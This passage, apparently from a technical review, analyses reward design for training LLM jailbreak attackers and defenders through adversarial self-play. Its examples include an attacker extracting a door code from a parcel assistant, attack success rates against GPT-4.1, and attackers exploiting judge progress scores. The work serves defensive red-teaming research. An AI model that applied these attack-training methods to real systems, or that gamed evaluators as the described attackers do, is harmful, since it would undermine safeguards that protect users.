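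The defender's safety and helpfulness rewards don't compete in the same way, because each of its groups uses only one of the two. Separate normalisation therefore mainly changes what the attacker learns, and any benefit to the defender probably comes from training against a better attacker.

### The set-up problem

Suppose two attacks on the parcel assistant each last three turns, and a score of at least 0.8 counts as success. The first attack scores 0, 0 and 0.9. Its opening questions draw harmless answers that make the last request work. The second scores 0.3 in every turn because the defender keeps giving away minor details, but the attack never obtains the code. Both attacks total 0.9, so a designer who rewards the sum gives the successful attack and the failed one the same reward.

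Scoring the turns separately creates a different problem. The next table shows the advantages under four reward rules when all six turns are pooled into one group, as in AdvGRPO. The third rule adds a bonus of 1 at the end of the successful episode.

| Turn | Score | Own score only | Reward-to-go | Reward-to-go with success bonus | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, turn 1 | 0 | −1 | +0.65 | +0.97 | +1 |
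| Success, turn 2 | 0 | −1 | +0.65 | +0.97 | +1 |
| Success, turn 3 | 0.9 | +2 | +0.65 | +0.97 | +1 |
| Failure, turn 1 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.65 | −0.52 | −1 |
| Failure, turn 2 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.97 | −1 |
| Failure, turn 3 | 0.3 | 0 | −1.96 | −1.41 | −1 |

When each turn receives only its own score, this update discourages the two questions that prepared the success and neither encourages nor discourages the failed attack's turns. An opening question that scores zero gets no credit for helping later, so over many episodes the attack score does not favour useful zero-scoring openings over useless ones. The score favours openings that extract a small detail immediately, even if they make the defender more cautious afterwards.

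Reward-to-go passes the final 0.9 back to the preparatory turns, but the first turn of the failed attack also has 0.9 still to come, so it gets equal credit. The failed attack's last turn gets the least credit, partly because less reward remains at the end. Comparing each turn only with others in the same position would remove that effect, but the two attacks' first turns would still tie. The success bonus breaks the tie, and as it grows, the advantages approach those in the last column.

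The defender has the same problem in reverse. Its reward is one minus the attack score, so it earns 1, 1 and 0.1 over the three turns of the conversation where it reveals the code. The first two replies get the full reward even though they made the leak possible.

It is unclear how much this harms AdvGRPO in practice, because its message score can reward a sensible build-up, the attacker's instructions already describe a strategy, and three turns leave little room for long preparation. The problem should be more serious in longer conversations, where more of the attacker's work comes before any reply that a judge would call harmful.

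### AdvGRPO's results and ablation

*Learning to Attack and Defend* tested its multi-turn attackers on AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, allowing up to five turns. A 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 90% of the AdvBench requests and 91% of the HarmBench ones, compared with about 79% on both for its single-turn counterpart. Extra turns also helped the untrained model, whose success rate rose from 23% to 59% on AdvBench and from 33% to 60% on HarmBench. Part of the multi-turn attacker's lead may therefore come from having several tries and seeing the replies.

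The same uncertainty applies to a comparison with SEMA, an earlier method whose attacker writes all its messages in advance. AdvGRPO's attacker beat SEMA's by 9 to 10.5 percentage points on HarmBench against three defenders it had not trained against, but SEMA's did better against two of the three on AdvBench. The paper suggests that AdvGRPO generalises better because its attacker adapts to each reply. However, an attacker that reads replies could also have this advantage when trained with a terminal reward.

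AdvGRPO's ablation changes three parts of the joint training of attacker and defender, one at a time, to find out which ones matter. One variant adds the weighted rewards before normalising them. Another switches between updating the attacker and the defender after every step instead of every ten. A third starts with an untrained attacker instead of one that has already practised single-turn attacks. Each version ran three times for 300 steps. The table gives the average success rates of attacks on the resulting defenders, with standard deviations across runs.

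| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 1.9% ± 0.6 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 | 2.1% ± 1.4 |
| Switching after every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 | 1.9% ± 0.5 |
| Untrained attacker at the start | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 | 3.1% ± 2.2 |

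The full method has the lowest average on three tests and ties for the lowest on the fourth. On most tests, its results also varied less than those of the versions without separate normalisation or a practised attacker. However, each version had only three runs, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On WildJailbreak, for example, separate normalisation lowered the average by 8.6 points, but the runs without it had a standard deviation of 14.9. Compliance with harmless requests barely changed.

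The problem of uniform groups may explain why it helps to start with a practised attacker. When both models start untrained, the defender quickly dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. Starting with a practised attacker keeps the scores varied without changing the reward.

The ablation does not isolate the effect of the per-turn reward, because every version keeps it. The paper also labels the defenders in its main safety results as single-turn, and the full method's scores in the ablation are close to theirs. If the ablation also used single-turn episodes, the per-turn reward would have been the same as a terminal reward. The multi-turn attackers were trained against GPT-4.1, which was not trained in response.

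AdvGRPO, GPT-Red and Self-RedTeam do not include a controlled comparison of terminal and per-turn rewards. That would require training the same attacker and defender twice in multi-turn conversations, changing only the type of reward.

### Turn-level credit without an opponent

Studies of single agents offer more direct evidence. These agents search the web, solve puzzles or use software tools, and nothing in their environment learns to defeat them. A useful search remains useful as the agent improves, whereas a defender can learn to resist an attack message that used to work. Most research on credit assignment concerns single agents, and only four of the 56 core methods in Zhang's survey are for multiple agents.

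Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents that answer difficult questions through long sequences of searches. The training program knows the right answer. After each search or page visit, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript, and the program measures how probable that model finds the right answer. It converts the probability into a gap, *d*, which shrinks as the answer becomes more likely. The credit for turn *k* is

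$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_{\text{before } k}}{d_{\text{after } k}}$$

A turn that halves the gap earns a reward of about 0.69. If the gap goes from 4 to 2, stays at 2 and then falls to 1, the three turns earn 0.69, 0 and 0.69. The total depends only on the first and last gaps, so searches that leave the gap unchanged add nothing.

This credit also undervalues turns that set up later ones. A search may return links that don't make the answer more likely, with the evidence appearing only when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore give each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns, with each later turn counting for 80% as much as the one before. Credits of 0, 0 and 0.9 become about 0.24, 0.40 and 0.90. Their total is larger than the original 0.9, so it no longer depends only on where the transcript starts and ends. The method also passes some of the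 final outcome to turns near the end and keeps the usual outcome-based advantage as the main signal.

TRACE raised the average score on four search benchmarks from 29.5% with outcome-only GRPO to 34.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 32.5% to 38.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one. On one benchmark, the smaller model scored 30.0% with GRPO and 35.6% with TRACE's best look-ahead, but only 28.9% with the longest look-ahead tested. Giving turn credit too much weight also reduced the gain. Each variation was run only once. GiGPO, which also assigns credit to individual turns, averaged 3 points lower than GRPO on both models.

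The method requires a short, known answer, such as a door code. Most harmful replies can take too many forms for a single text to represent them all.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic instead. The critic predicts the final result before each reply and before each token, a small piece of text that the model generates in one step. The turn-level predictions set the credit for the whole reply, and the token-level ones adjust the credit within it. The researchers compared VETTA with other methods on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box onto a target. The sparse reward is 10 for solving the puzzle. The dense version also deducts 0.1 per step, adds 1 when a box reaches a target and deducts 1 when a box leaves one.

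| Method | How it assigns credit | Success with sparse reward | Success with dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One advantage for the whole episode | 28.7% | 60.9% |
| GiGPO | Also compares actions from the same state | 63.8% | 47.7% |
| PPO* | Critic with token-level predictions | 35.4% | 29.2% |
| Turn-PPO | Critic with turn-level predictions | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| VETTA | Critic with predictions at both levels | 84.9% | 80.7% |

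The dense reward more than doubled GRPO's success rate, barely changed Turn-PPO's and lowered the other three. With the sparse reward alone, changing how training assigned credit raised the success rate from 28.7% to 84.9%. A designer may therefore gain more from estimating each turn's contribution than from adding rewards.

The comparison is weaker evidence about rewards for partial progress than it seems, because the puzzles contain only one box. Reaching the target is therefore the same event as solving the puzzle, and the main addition during play is a penalty for each step. Chen and colleagues also trained only one model for each method and reward, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

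In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined what outcome-only training teaches by comparing a model's next actions in the same situations before and after GRPO training. The trained model chose a better action than the original in only 46.8% of states in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a grid puzzle. After a deliberately introduced mistake, it chose better in about two-thirds of cases. Its higher overall success therefore came largely from recovering from errors. An attacker can often recover from a failed request this way, but a defender can't take back a code it has revealed.

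Turn-level signals helped when they were accurate. In FrozenLake, a program can calculate the exact value of every move, and rewarding moves by those values made the agent more reliable when it had few turns. GiGPO also helped there. With a quarter of the usual turns, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% of puzzles in at least one of eight attempts after GiGPO, compared with 28.7% after GRPO and 30.3% before training.

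The benefit largely disappeared on BFCL, a test of software tool use in which no program can calculate the value of each step. With a quarter of the turns, the same model succeeded on 3.0% of tasks before training, 2.5% after GRPO, 3.4% after GiGPO and 4.2% after PPO, which uses a critic. Varying the turn limit during GRPO training, while still rewarding only the outcome, raised success to 8.5%.

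Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol score each proposed action from 0 to 10. Even with this strong judge, the scores were not a consistently good guide across tasks, especially on BFCL. Attack conversations are closer to BFCL than to FrozenLake because the designer can only estimate a turn's value.

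## Per-turn rewards that leave the equilibrium unchanged

A judge can only estimate how far an attack has progressed, and an attacker trained on those estimates may learn to raise them without causing the failure. Potential-based shaping is meant to prevent this. It adds to the attacker's reward when the estimate rises, subtracts from it when the estimate falls, and cancels any net shaping reward at the end, so the total reward for the episode depends only on the real outcome.

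### Paying for changes in potential

A potential, written Φ, assigns a number to every state of the conversation. When the conversation moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the player receives an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the change in potential.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe early failures of poorly designed bonuses. A bicycle-riding robot rewarded for moving towards its goal learned to ride in small circles, and a football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. If the bicycle robot's bonus had been a change in potential, it would have lost as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding towards it. Similarly, in the parcel assistant example, a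 fixed bonus of 0.1 for every mention of the keypad rewards an attacker five times for five mentions, whereas a bonus based on changes in a progress score rewards only the first mention if the score then stays at 0.6.

The factor γ matters when training discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, but the designer leaves it out of the formula and rewards the plain change in potential. An attacker that gains 0.5 in the first turn and loses it in the tenth ends with a discounted total of about 0.31, because the late loss is discounted more than the early gain. With γ in the formula, the attacker loses 0.05 for each turn it holds the potential at 0.5, and the discounted total is exactly zero.

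Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves a single agent's best policies unchanged. Their result covers environments in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally afterwards. As Forbes and colleagues restate the result, the value after shaping is

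$$Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

Shaping subtracts the current state's potential from the value of every action available there, so the ranking of those actions does not change. If two messages are worth 0.3 and 0.1 in a state with a potential of 0.5, shaping changes their values to −0.2 and −0.4, and the first is still better by 0.2.

### From one agent to two players

The single-agent result covers an attacker training against a frozen defender, but not one training against a defender that is also learning. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) extended the proof to stochastic games, in which the next state depends on all the players' actions. It showed that potential-based shaping is sufficient and necessary to guarantee that the Nash equilibria stay the same. Devlin and Kudenko published a proof of sufficiency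 alone while that article was under review.

If every player's extra reward has the potential-based form, with a potential of zero in every state that ends the game, then the shaped game has the same equilibria as the original. This holds even if the potentials are badly chosen or differ between players. Over a whole episode, each player's shaping rewards add up to minus that player's potential in the starting state, so giving the attacker and defender different potentials shifts the sum of their payoffs only by a constant.

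This form is necessary only in the sense that, for any extra reward without it, there may be some game whose equilibrium that reward changes. Lu and colleagues construct such a game with three states, where one player can go to the end directly or through an intermediate state. Suppose the extra reward gives 0.1 more in total for the detour than for the direct route. No undiscounted potential could do this, because it would give the same total for any two routes with the same start and end. The game's ordinary reward is then half that difference, 0.05, for the direct route and zero for the detour. The player should go directly under the ordinary reward alone, but adding the extra reward makes the detour better by 0.05.

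Changes other than potential-based shaping can also leave the equilibrium of a particular game unchanged. Doubling every reward, for example, preserves all preferences, although the added amount is usually not a difference in potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. To use one of these other changes, a designer has to know the task well enough to check that the change is harmless, whereas potential-based shaping requires no such knowledge.

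### The proof for a conversation

La Malfa and colleagues prove a version for conversations with a fixed number of turns and no discounting. It needs only addition. Let *h*ₜ be the conversation after turn *t*, and let Φₜ(*h*ₜ) be its potential, which may depend on everything said so far. The conversation has *T* turns and ends with a terminal reward *R*(*h*_T) for the attacker. The shaped rewards are

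$$\tilde r_t = \Phi_t(h_t) - \Phi_{t-1}(h_{t-1}) \quad \text{for } t < T$$

$$\tilde r_T = R(h_T) + \Phi_T(h_T) - \Phi_{T-1}(h_{T-1})$$

The theorem requires the first potential to be a constant *c*₀ and the last a constant *c*_T, however the conversation goes. For three turns, the total is

$$(\Phi_1 - c_0) + (\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + (c_3 - \Phi_2) + R = R + c_3 - c_0$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The same happens with any number of turns, so

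$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = R(h_T) + (c_T - c_0)$$

This holds for every conversation, so it also holds on average. For any pair of strategies, the attacker's expected payoff in the shaped game is its original expected payoff plus a constant that neither player can influence. The attacker therefore ranks its strategies against any given defender in the same order as before. The same is true for the defender, because it receives the negative of each reward. Both players keep the same best responses, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

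The judge's per-turn scores do not have to be accurate for this to work. If an attacker misleads the judge into scoring a hopeless conversation at 0.9, the attacker collects the reward for that score and loses it again at the end. The scores may even vary at random, as long as the training program stores each one and subtracts the same number in the next turn. If the program instead had the judge rescore the earlier conversation and got a different number, the terms would no longer cancel. An error in the final verdict does matter, because it changes *R* itself.

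### Why the last potential must be constant

The final progress score varies between conversations because some attacks finish closer to success than others. The table shows what happens when an attack fails and receives a terminal reward of 0. Progress starts at 0, and the potential is progress multiplied by a weight of 1.5.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's progress score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
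| Reward if the last score is kept | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| Reward if the last potential is 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.75 | 0 |

If the designer keeps the last score, the failed attack earns 1.35, more than the terminal reward of 1 for a success. This can change the attacker's best strategy. Suppose one strategy always fails with a final progress score of 0.9. Another obtains the code half the time, ending with a score of 1, and otherwise ends with a score of 0. Their expected rewards are 0 and 0.5 in the original game, but 1.35 and 1.25 with the last score kept, so the attacker now earns more from the strategy that never succeeds.

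Setting the last potential to 0 restores the original values of 0 and 0.5. It also gives the third turn in the table a reward of −0.75, even though that turn brought the attack closer to its goal. If the same attack had succeeded, the third turn would have received 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the three rewards would have added up to 1.

Forbes and colleagues trace this correction to Grzes, who noticed in 2017 that the original formula leaves a term behind when an episode ends. That term depends on the final state, which the agent can influence. Grzes fixed this by setting the potential to zero at the last step, whenever that comes. Any other constant would also work without discounting, but with discounting, a nonzero constant would be discounted less in a short episode than in a long one, so the length of the conversation would affect the reward.

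In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the correction to a potential that comes from a general-purpose model. They trained teams in a football simulation. Their program draws the state of the match as an image, and a vision-language model measures how closely the image fits a sentence such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". That similarity is the potential, and it is set to zero at the final step. A second model chooses between several such sentences during training, which changes the potential. Ma and colleagues cite a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that potentials may change over time without altering the Nash equilibria. In an attack conversation, a judge's progress score could replace the image similarity, with the same correction at the end.

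La Malfa and colleagues give a one-turn example of a reward that does change the equilibrium. The defender can answer or refuse, and both choices have a terminal payoff of 0, so every strategy is an equilibrium strategy, including any random mixture of the two. If the designer adds a reward of 1 for answering, the only equilibrium strategy is to answer every time. This reward depends on the defender's action in the last turn, so it can't be a difference between two constants.

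In this example, the bonus only breaks a tie. If answering revealed the door code and lowered the defender's payoff by 0.5, the same bonus would outweigh that loss, and the defender would give the code away.

### Shaping as a reference level

The theorem concerns the total reward for an episode, but training also depends on how the program divides credit among the turns. Suppose it gives each turn its full reward-to-go. Adding up the shaped rewards from turn *t* onwards gives

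$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \tilde r_k = R(h_T) + c_T - \Phi_{t-1}(h_{t-1})$$

The later potentials cancel as before, so the credit for turn *t* is the terminal reward minus the potential of the conversation before that turn. For the failed attack in the table, with the last potential set to 0, the three turns receive credits of 0, −0.30 and −0.75. For a successful attack with the same progress, they receive 1, 0.70 and 0.25. In both cases, shaping lowers the second turn's credit by 0.30 and the third's by 0.75.

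Subtracting a number that was already settled before the player wrote its text doesn't change the average update. In a given state *s*, the probabilities of all possible texts *y* add up to 1, so the changes in those probabilities add up to zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If the program multiplies every term on the left by the same potential, the sum is still zero. Potential-based shaping with full reward-to-go is therefore a reference level, like the running averages in SPIRAL, except that it varies with the state of the conversation. It changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction.

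A good potential makes the updates less noisy. Suppose half of all first turns lead to a promising position, from which 60% of attacks succeed, and the other half lead to a poor one, from which 10% succeed. The update for the second turn multiplies a gradient by the difference between the reward (1 or 0) and the reference level. The next table gives the average square of that multiplier, which roughly determines the variance if the gradients are similar in size.

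| Reference level for the second turn | Average squared multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| Overall success rate, 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Potential of 0.6 in promising positions and 0.1 in poor ones | 0.17 |
| The same two potentials the wrong way round | 0.42 |

The accurate potential reduces the noise by about a quarter compared with a single average. The reversed potential makes the noise worse than using no reference level, even though the equilibrium and the average update are the same in every row. The potential's weight also affects the noise. With terminal rewards of 1 and 0, a potential equal to the success rate needs a weight of 1. With rewards of +1 and −1, it needs a weight of 2, because the expected reward rises by 2 as the success rate goes from 0 to 1.

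The equivalence also limits how much shaping can help an attacker that almost never succeeds. The starting potential is the same in every episode, so shaping leaves the credit for the first turn unchanged. If all ten attempts in a group fail, their first turns receive identical credit. Their second turns may receive different credit, but the differences come from how promising the position was before the attacker wrote that turn, not from what it wrote. On average, correctly applied shaping does not reward a failed attack for partial progress.

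Under standard GRPO, shaping doesn't even affect the noise. It adds the same constant to each episode's total reward, and GRPO gives every turn of an episode the same advantage, so the advantages don't change. Shaping can affect training only if the algorithm calculates credit separately for different turns. If the algorithm then divides by a standard deviation that includes the shaped rewards, the size of the updates also changes, and shaping is only approximately equivalent to an ordinary baseline.

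Shaping can speed up other kinds of training, such as Q-learning, much more. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the value of each action and updates it one step at a time, so a final reward takes many updates to affect the estimates for the opening moves. Lu and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Wiewiora that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as starting it with particular values, so a good potential acts as a good first guess at those values.

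### Training each turn on its own reward

A designer who wants to reward progress immediately might train each turn on only its own shaped reward. Potential-based shaping then no longer guarantees that the equilibrium stays the same, because nothing is subtracted from an early turn's reward when its progress turns out not to help.

Suppose the attacker has two possible openings. The first raises the judge's progress score to 0.4 but leads to success only 10% of the time. The second raises it to 0.1 and leads to success 30% of the time. If each turn is credited only with its own reward, a weight of 1.5 gives the openings 0.60 and 0.15, so training favours the first. The final turn loses the reward for earlier progress, but that penalty affects only the last message, so it doesn't train the model to change its opening. With full reward-to-go and a final potential of 0, the openings' expected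 credit is 0.10 and 0.30, so training favours the second.

Training each turn only on its own reward, as in AdvGRPO, amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. The shaping formula, γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), then reduces to −Φ(*s*), which does not reward progress. A reward of Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) has the right form when the attacker counts later rewards in full (γ = 1), but not when it ignores them.

One important exception is to use the true value of a state as its potential, as Ng, Harada and Russell suggested. This value is the total reward the player can still expect from that state. Lu and colleagues show that with the value at equilibrium as the potential, an action's value in the shaped game is just its immediate shaped reward, with nothing further expected from later turns. In the example, a potential equal to the actual success rate, with a weight of 1, would give the openings rewards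 of 0.10 and 0.30, the same as the full reward-to-go.

Lu and colleagues point out that a designer can't calculate these values without a model of the environment and can only look for a good approximation. In self-play, the approximation also has to change as the opponent changes, and a judge that reads only the text may not make that adjustment.

### How La Malfa and colleagues trained their models

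La Malfa and colleagues tested multi-turn self-play on three open models, using turn rewards modelled on their theorem. After each defender reply, a judge gives a score from 0 to 100 for how far the conversation as a whole has moved towards the harmful goal. Dividing by 100 gives the progress Φₜ, which starts at 0. In addition to any terminal reward, the players receive

$$r_t^{\text{attacker}} = 1.5\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad r_t^{\text{defender}} = -1.5\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

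and the reward for the final verdict is added to the last turn. The trained attackers and defenders mostly improved, although the defenders also refused more harmless requests.

La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure departs from the theorem in two ways. It keeps the judge's last score, so the attacker's total includes 1.5 times its final progress, as in the row of the earlier table that totals 1.35. It also trains each player's text in a turn on that turn's reward alone instead of the reward-to-go. They therefore describe the theorem as a motivation for their reward and don't claim that their training preserves the equilibrium. Their verdict rewards are also not exactly zero-sum.

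In the main run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the models hold ten conversations for each harmful request. The program ranks them by each player's total reward and trains only on each player's best two, or best five later in the run. Since the attacker's total includes its final progress, a failed attack with a high score can be selected ahead of others. The program selects conversations before it calculates advantages, so the update is no longer an unbiased estimate based on the whole group.

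Keeping the last score might be reasonable if the designer considers a nearly complete harmful answer almost as bad as a complete one, because progress is then part of the real objective and not just a shaping term. The parcel assistant fails when the door code appears in a reply, so keeping the last score there would reward partial progress that the designer never meant to count.

### Conflict between the players' updates

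When the attacker and defender share weights, the reward also affects how much their updates interfere with each other. Wen and colleagues had objected to such sharing, and La Malfa and colleagues measured the interference. They took 250 harmful requests and 250 benign ones, had the models hold a conversation about each, and calculated the update each player would receive. They compared the two updates using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that the updates point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposed.

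| Players and weights compared | Reward | Mean cosine on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model in both roles, shared weights | Terminal only | −0.057 |
| Untrained model in both roles, shared weights | With turn rewards | −0.010 |
| Trained players, updates calculated for the shared weights | With turn rewards | −0.005 |
| Trained players, each with its own weights | With turn rewards | −0.0001 |

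When the two players shared weights, their updates conflicted about six times as much under the terminal reward as under turn rewards. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the difference to turn rewards spreading credit across the conversation, which makes the players' updates less closely related.

All of these angles are close to 90 degrees. Two unrelated updates to so many weights would typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero, so the average of −0.010 is small but farther from zero than chance would explain. With turn rewards, 66% of the conversations about harmful requests had a negative cosine. On average, applying both updates to the same weights cancelled 0.9% of the squared length of their sum.

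Two checks support the view that the opposing rewards cause the conflict. When the researchers paired the attacker's update from one conversation with the defender's from another, the mean cosine was +0.001. When they removed the rewards and made each player's own text more likely, it was +0.059. The updates also conflicted somewhat on benign requests. The researchers attribute this to their reward table, in which the attacker loses 1 whenever the request is benign and the defender gains 1 for a helpful answer.

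The smaller conflict does not show that the players learn better from turn rewards. A noisier reward would also make the two updates look less related, and an uninformative potential adds this kind of noise. The comparison used the turn rewards from the actual training procedure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of shaping that satisfies the theorem. It also covers only one model and compares individual updates, not the players that training would produce.

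In their own training, La Malfa and colleagues avoid the conflict by giving each player a separate adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model. The design comes from an earlier method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. For Qwen, the adapters contain 30 to 70 million weights in total, about 0.2% to 0.3% of the model's size. The two adapters share no weights, so one player's update can't overwrite the other's, whatever the reward.

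They also prove that if the attacker stays fixed and the defender's expected reward changes smoothly with its weights, a small enough step along the defender's exact gradient improves that reward. In practice, the attacker is learning too. Its updates don't change the defender's adapter, but they do change the conversations the defender learns from, so a step that helped against the old attacker may not help after the attacker updates.

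### Reaching the equilibrium

Training may fail to find an equilibrium even when the rewards preserve it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that a player can treat its opponent as part of a fixed environment only while the opponent's strategy stays the same. When both sides learn at once, guarantees for a single learner no longer apply. Garrido-Merchán also discusses impossibility results that rule out a general guarantee of convergence to a Nash equilibrium for uncoupled learning, in which each player updates its strategy without considering the other's payoffs.

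In the small game with requests A and B, players that alternate best responses can keep switching indefinitely. Potential-based shaping doesn't prevent this cycle because it leaves every best response unchanged.

Equilibria are easier to find in two-player zero-sum games than in games in general. With some simple learning rules, the average of a player's past strategies approaches an equilibrium even while its current strategy keeps cycling. This is of limited help to a developer who releases the latest defender, since it may be at any point in the cycle.

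Many games also have more than one equilibrium, and the theorem preserves all of them, including those the designer would rather avoid. If only safety counts, refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy for the defender, and so is helping honest customers while never revealing the code. Both strategies have the same payoff, so shaping that satisfies the theorem gives the defender no reason to prefer the helpful one.

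## How rewards affect the attacker's exploration

To explore, an attacker has to try messages whose results it can't predict. Potential-based shaping doesn't help much with this because, on average, it gives a failed attack no credit for partial progress. Exploration can fail early in training because the attacker has no successes to learn from, or later because it keeps succeeding the same way and stops looking for other ways. A reward that solves one problem can make the other worse.

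### Reaching a first success

When every attempt fails, an outcome reward gives them all the same score, but a reward for partial progress can still rank them. If one message gets a refusal from the parcel assistant and another gets a minor detail about the depot, the second scores slightly higher and training makes it more likely. The attacker can then build on that message until an attempt obtains the door code. This works only if the messages that get details also bring the attacker closer to the code.

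*Learning to Attack and Defend* trains the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B as an attacker. Before training, it succeeded against GPT-4.1 on none of the AdvBench requests and 0.5% of the HarmBench ones. Reasoning models often recognised that the task was adversarial and held back. AdvGRPO's reasoning reward was zero when the reasoning showed no commitment to the task. This reward started near zero, but the attacker stopped holding back after about ten training steps. After training, it succeeded on 79.1% of the AdvBench requests and 71.0% of the HarmBench ones. It's unclear how much the reasoning reward contributed, because the ablation doesn't remove it.

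RL-Hammer and AutoInject, two methods for training prompt-injection attackers, also address the lack of early successes. *Learning to Attack and Defend* describes their techniques as graded rewards from several target models and comparison-based feedback. With several targets, an attack can earn some reward for working on an easy model before it works on a hard one.

### Training the attacker first

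Another solution is to let the attacker practise against a frozen defender before joint training begins. AdvGRPO first trains the attacker to write single messages, and can then train that version on multi-turn conversations. In joint training, the single-turn attacker faces an untrained defender, and the two take turns learning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that the attacker earned high rewards at first while the defender struggled. The defender then improved, and both players' rewards fluctuated until they settled after about 500 steps.

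Practice changes only the attacker's starting point in the joint game, so it does not change the game's equilibria. In AdvGRPO's ablation, defenders were also safer on average when the attacker had practised.

A larger attacker also produced a safer defender. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 31.7% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter defender trained with an attacker of the same size, and 21.2% of the time when the attacker had 14 billion parameters. However, the defender's compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts fell from 95.6% to 88.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

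An attacker that practises against one frozen defender may settle on whatever works against that defender and then start joint training with a narrow set of attacks.

### Fading out a dense reward

A designer can also give the attacker a dense reward, with feedback at every step, and remove it once the attacker has learned the basics. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, did this while using competitive self-play to train simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to race, block each other, wrestle and take penalty kicks. Winning usually earned 1,000 and losing −1,000, but a body that can't yet walk almost never scores a penalty by moving at random.

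The researchers therefore began with rewards for skills such as standing and moving towards the goal. If *s*ₜ is this exploration reward at step *t* and *R* is the reward for the result at the final step *T*, the player receives

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1 - \alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\,R$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[t = T]$ equals 1 at the final step and 0 before it. The weight α falls linearly from 1 to 0, after which the reward depends only on the result. In a typical run, the exploration reward lasted for about 10% to 15% of training.

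Bansal and colleagues then matched these agents against others that had kept the exploration reward throughout, alongside the reward for winning. The agents whose exploration reward had been faded out won by a clear margin in both sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The others had learned to collect the exploration reward. The wrestlers stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, the goalkeepers stood without defending, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal, which made them easy to stop. This was partly because a humanoid wrestler earned a reward of 5 for every step it stayed upright, so 200 steps of standing earned as much as a win, before discounting and small deductions.

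The same thing can happen to an attacker with a progress reward. The previous section compared a strategy that always fails but ends with a progress score of 0.9 to one that obtains the code half the time and otherwise ends with a score of 0. If the progress reward is 1.5 times the final score, Bansal and colleagues' formula gives these expected rewards as α falls.

| Weight α | Always fails, with high progress | Succeeds half the time |
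|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Fading α restores the right objective, and the successful strategy becomes the better one once α drops below about 0.45. By then, however, the attacker may have almost stopped using it, and fading alone won't bring it back. If the strategy appears in only 1% of attempts, about 90% of groups of ten won't contain it, so training can't reinforce it in those groups.

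The weight of a shaping reward also has to reach zero, because merely reducing it gives no general guarantee of preserving the best policies. Forbes and colleagues discuss PIES, a 2022 method that preserves them by lowering the weight step by step to zero. They add that PIES works by removing the shaping reward from part of training, so the designer has to balance the reward's benefits against its side effects.

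Later work with language models has used other approaches. AdvGRPO keeps its reward weights fixed and makes the task harder in stages. GPT-Red starts from GPT-5.5, which can already find some attacks, and lets the attacker test drafts before submitting one. GPT-Red's prompt-injection reward has no progress bonus to fade out.

### Why rewarding success narrows the attacks

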